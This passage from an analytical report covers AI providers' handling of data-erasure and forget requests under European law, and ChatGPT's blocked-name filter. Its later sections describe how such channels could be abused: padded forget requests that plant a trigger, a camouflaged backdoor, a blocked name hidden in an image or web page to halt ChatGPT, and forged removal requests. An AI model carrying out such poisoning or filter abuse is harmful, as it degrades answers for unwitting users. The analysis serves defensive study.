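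In June 2023 someone in the Netherlands asked OpenAI for a copy of all the personal data it had used to train its models, and later complained to the Dutch regulator about the reply. The complaint went to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which published the outcome in its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2025). OpenAI told the complainant that its training data is not organized by person and has no index like a search engine's. It said it could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that this would not find every mention of someone. It searched for the complainant's email address and found nothing.

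The complainant also objected to the use of their data for training. OpenAI replied that it would filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and would not train on content from their account. No change to existing models appears in the record. A filter that matches an email address would miss a web page that gives only the person's name, so the next model could learn the same facts. The regulator did not rule on whether the filter was enough. It treated the complaint as settled because the complainant did not reply to its last message.

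Anthropic likewise says it doesn't link personal data in its training material to individuals, which limits its ability to find data about a particular person. Someone worried about an answer from Claude can send the company the answer, the prompt or the relevant web addresses. Anthropic then considers the request under local law and may decline it. An archived version of its privacy policy also lets people request a correction when an output contains false personal data about them.

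Google's April 2024 privacy page for Gemini stated that some laws may let people object to the processing of their data or ask for corrections to inaccurate personal data in Gemini's responses. According to the October 2026 version, users can turn off the "Keep activity" setting to prevent Google from training models on their future chats, unless they send feedback.

Meta began training on the public posts of adult European users on May 27, 2025. HmbBfDI's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025), a guide from Hamburg's data protection authority, explains that Facebook and Instagram users can object without giving a reason and that Meta confirms the objection directly. The objection covers only future training and doesn't cover photos of the person that other people have posted. Meta says that an objection is not a request to delete personal information.

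A separate form covers data that Meta obtained from other sources, and descriptions of it conflict. AARP, an American organization for older people, lists an option to delete third-party information used to build AI. Redact, a privacy software company, reports that the form accepts only complaints about personal information in an AI response. The form may have changed or differ between countries. Even the deletion option refers to the information Meta used, not to the weights of a trained model. Meta has released the weights of its Llama models, and it can't change copies that people have downloaded.

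If providers handle requests as these documents suggest, an outsider could not carry out most of the attacks in the experiments. For example, adding "please" to a forget set has no effect if nobody trains a model on that text. Song and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o is the closest test on a commercial system, but it used a fine-tuning service and changed only the researchers' own copy of the model.

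### What European law asks for

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when an organization processed the data unlawfully or no longer needs it. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression. Deleting a record from a database is straightforward, but Article 17 doesn't explain what erasure means for a model's weights. Whether the right applies to the weights depends largely on whether they contain personal data.

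OpenAI argues in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that its models contain no copies of their training text. It says that training adjusts a model's parameters and that the model doesn't retain the sentences it processes. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which coordinates national regulators, is more cautious. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a model's parameters may absorb personal data in mathematical form and that people may be able to extract it. Regulators therefore have to decide case by case whether a model is anonymous.

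A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood both of someone extracting personal data about the people in its training set and of someone obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators have to consider every means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. If the model is anonymous and its operation involves no personal data, the GDPR doesn't apply to that operation.

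Unlearning that only suppresses an answer might fail this test, because optimized prompts can recover much of the suppressed knowledge. A regulator would have to decide whether anyone is reasonably likely to make that effort. An output filter has a similar weakness, especially in an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run them without the filter.

An EDPB opinion mentions unlearning as one way a provider could reduce the effect of its processing on individuals. People could report that a model has memorized their data and explain how to reproduce the problem, and the provider could then assess suitable unlearning techniques. The opinion also lists output filters and training methods that try to remove or suppress personal data. It calls these measures non-prescriptive, which leaves open whether a filter alone would satisfy a valid erasure request.

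Of the opinion's proposals, the one for reporting memorized data is most like the forget requests in the experiments. A provider could safely use the person's prompts to reproduce the problem, but training on them could expose the provider to attack, because the person would then choose the forget text, including any padding.

If regulators find that a provider broke the law, they can order it to erase part of the training data. If that is impossible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, as long as the measure is proportionate. They can consider whether the provider could fix the problem by retraining, and what that would cost.

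Later guidance has not required unlearning. In May 2025, HmbBfDI said that current technology cannot remove the influence of training data from a model. This is too strong in general, because retraining without the data would remove its influence, but it fits the evidence on methods that need less computation. In February 2026, the Data Protection Commission announced a European report on the right to erasure (*DPC welcomes publication of EDPB CEF implementation report*, 2026), which summarizes actions by 32 regulators during 2025 and recommends ways for organizations to handle the right better.

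Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, announced in 2024 that it had fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a six-month information campaign (*Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation*). Because OpenAI had since set up its European headquarters in Ireland, the Garante passed any continuing violations to the Irish regulator. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI’s €15m fine and it wasn’t even close*, an Italian court later annulled the decision because the Garante had lacked the authority to issue it, and did not decide the substantive questions.

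Some complaints concern statements that might not appear in any training text. The Vienna privacy group noyb filed its *Complaint* (2025) in Norway on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. It accuses OpenAI of producing inaccurate outputs about him and relies on the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. If a model invents a false statement, the provider may have no source text to delete, and even retraining without every page that mentions the person might not stop the model from inventing another. A filter or a correction may then be more useful than unlearning in the strict sense.

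### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late November 2024, users noticed that whenever ChatGPT was about to write the name "David Mayer", it deleted its partial reply and displayed an error message. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) lists five other names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The names did not trigger the error when developers used OpenAI's models through its programming interface. This suggests that OpenAI had added a filter to ChatGPT instead of making the underlying models forget anyone.

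According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024), OpenAI first said that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy, but later said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. Within about a week ChatGPT could write the name again, but The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reported that the other five names still triggered the error.

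It is unclear whether erasure requests were involved. According to The New York Times' *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, OpenAI would not comment on individual cases. What the people themselves have said points to different causes:

| Name | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Threatened to sue over a false claim that he had been imprisoned for bribery. OpenAI agreed in April 2023 to filter out the false statements. |
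| Jonathan Turley | Wrote about a false accusation of sexual harassment. He said that he had not sued and that OpenAI had not contacted him. |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Said that he had not asked OpenAI to exclude him. |
| Guido Scorza | Wrote in 2023 about using the GDPR to delete ChatGPT's data about him. |
| David Faber | No known complaint or request. |
| David Mayer | OpenAI called the block a mistake. David Mayer de Rothschild, whom many users suspected, said that he had made no request. |

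Scorza's case is the best evidence of a link to erasure requests. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* infers that OpenAI blocked his name in response to a deletion request, which is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Techdirt also criticizes Ars Technica for presenting what was mostly speculation as the known reason for the blocks. Legal action alone doesn't explain the blocks, because Ars Technica found no block on Mark Walters, a radio host who had sued OpenAI for defamation.

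### How someone could abuse a filter

A filter avoids damage to the weights, but a third party can still exploit it. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, put the blocked name "David Mayer" in faint text in an image of a math problem. The session stopped when ChatGPT processed the image, and an ordinary user might not have known why. Ars Technica points out that a website owner could likewise add a blocked name to a page to keep ChatGPT from processing it.

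This resembles the "please" trigger that Ren and colleagues planted, since in both cases harmless text stops the model from giving a useful answer. But the filter is much easier to repair, because it produces a visible error and the provider can remove a name without retraining anything. To exploit the filter, an attacker needs a name that is already on the list or a way to add one.

An honest request might be enough to add a name to the filter. Proof of identity shows that the requester is called David Mayer, but it doesn't rule out other people with the same name. If the provider blocks the name everywhere, a teacher with a student called David Mayer can't use ChatGPT to sort a class list. A private person who shares a politician's name could also cause ChatGPT to stop answering questions about the politician. As with proxy entities, the request would be legitimate, but it would harm someone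 it didn't mention. A narrower filter could avoid this by blocking only a particular claim about a particular person. OpenAI asks for links to specific chats, which would help it build such a filter.

OpenAI says that it judges accuracy from the material supplied with a request and cannot independently investigate disputed facts. A dishonest professional might therefore send forged or selective evidence to remove an accurate account of past misconduct. This is harder to do because OpenAI also considers whether the information helps people assess someone's professional conduct. Proof of identity should discourage people from getting around a per-person limit by sending hundreds of requests under different names.

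Search engines also accept removal requests from the public, and people have long sent them false ones to hide criticism or a competitor's pages. An open channel for chatbots would probably attract dishonest requests too, but this history is weak evidence of how often anyone would try to damage a model. A false request to a search engine has an immediate and predictable reward, because a particular link disappears. Someone who sends a forget request can't be sure that the provider will unlearn anything, or what effect it would have. Unlearning can also affect unrelated answers because it changes the model's weights, whereas hiding a link leaves the rest of the search index intact.

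Attackers could, in principle, also exploit the filtering of future training data. A contributor could post the poison and camouflage samples of the *ReVeil* attack from different accounts and object only to the use of the camouflage samples, which keep the trigger dormant. The next model would then learn the trigger without any unlearning. But the contributor would gain little, because never posting the camouflage would have the same effect on that model. They would also need enough posts to influence training on an enormous dataset.

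### Whether outsiders would notice an attack

None of these cases involves a known attempt to damage a model through a removal request. The people concerned wanted access to their data, corrections, or an end to false statements about themselves. This is only weak evidence that no such attempt has happened, because outsiders see little of the process. The Irish regulator's record leaves out the complainant's name, and OpenAI does not discuss individual cases.

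An outsider would notice an abrupt failure like the blocked names. Worse answers that appeared only when a prompt contained a common word would be harder to spot, and harder still to trace to a forget request. Users might attribute the errors to an ordinary update, since providers change their models, filters and hidden instructions for many reasons. Someone with saved answers from an earlier version could show that the model had changed, but not why.

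A researcher could learn more from open-weight models by comparing the weights of two versions and perhaps recovering words from the forgotten texts, as the attack in *TRACE* does. But this would not identify the requester or show whether they meant harm.

The provider can investigate much more easily than outsiders can. It could compare the model before and after an update, check the requests it processed in between, and repeat the unlearning without a suspicious request. Outsiders would normally learn of an attack only if the provider, the attacker, or a court or regulator made the evidence public. In the "David Mayer" case, users around the world could reproduce the failure but couldn't establish its cause.
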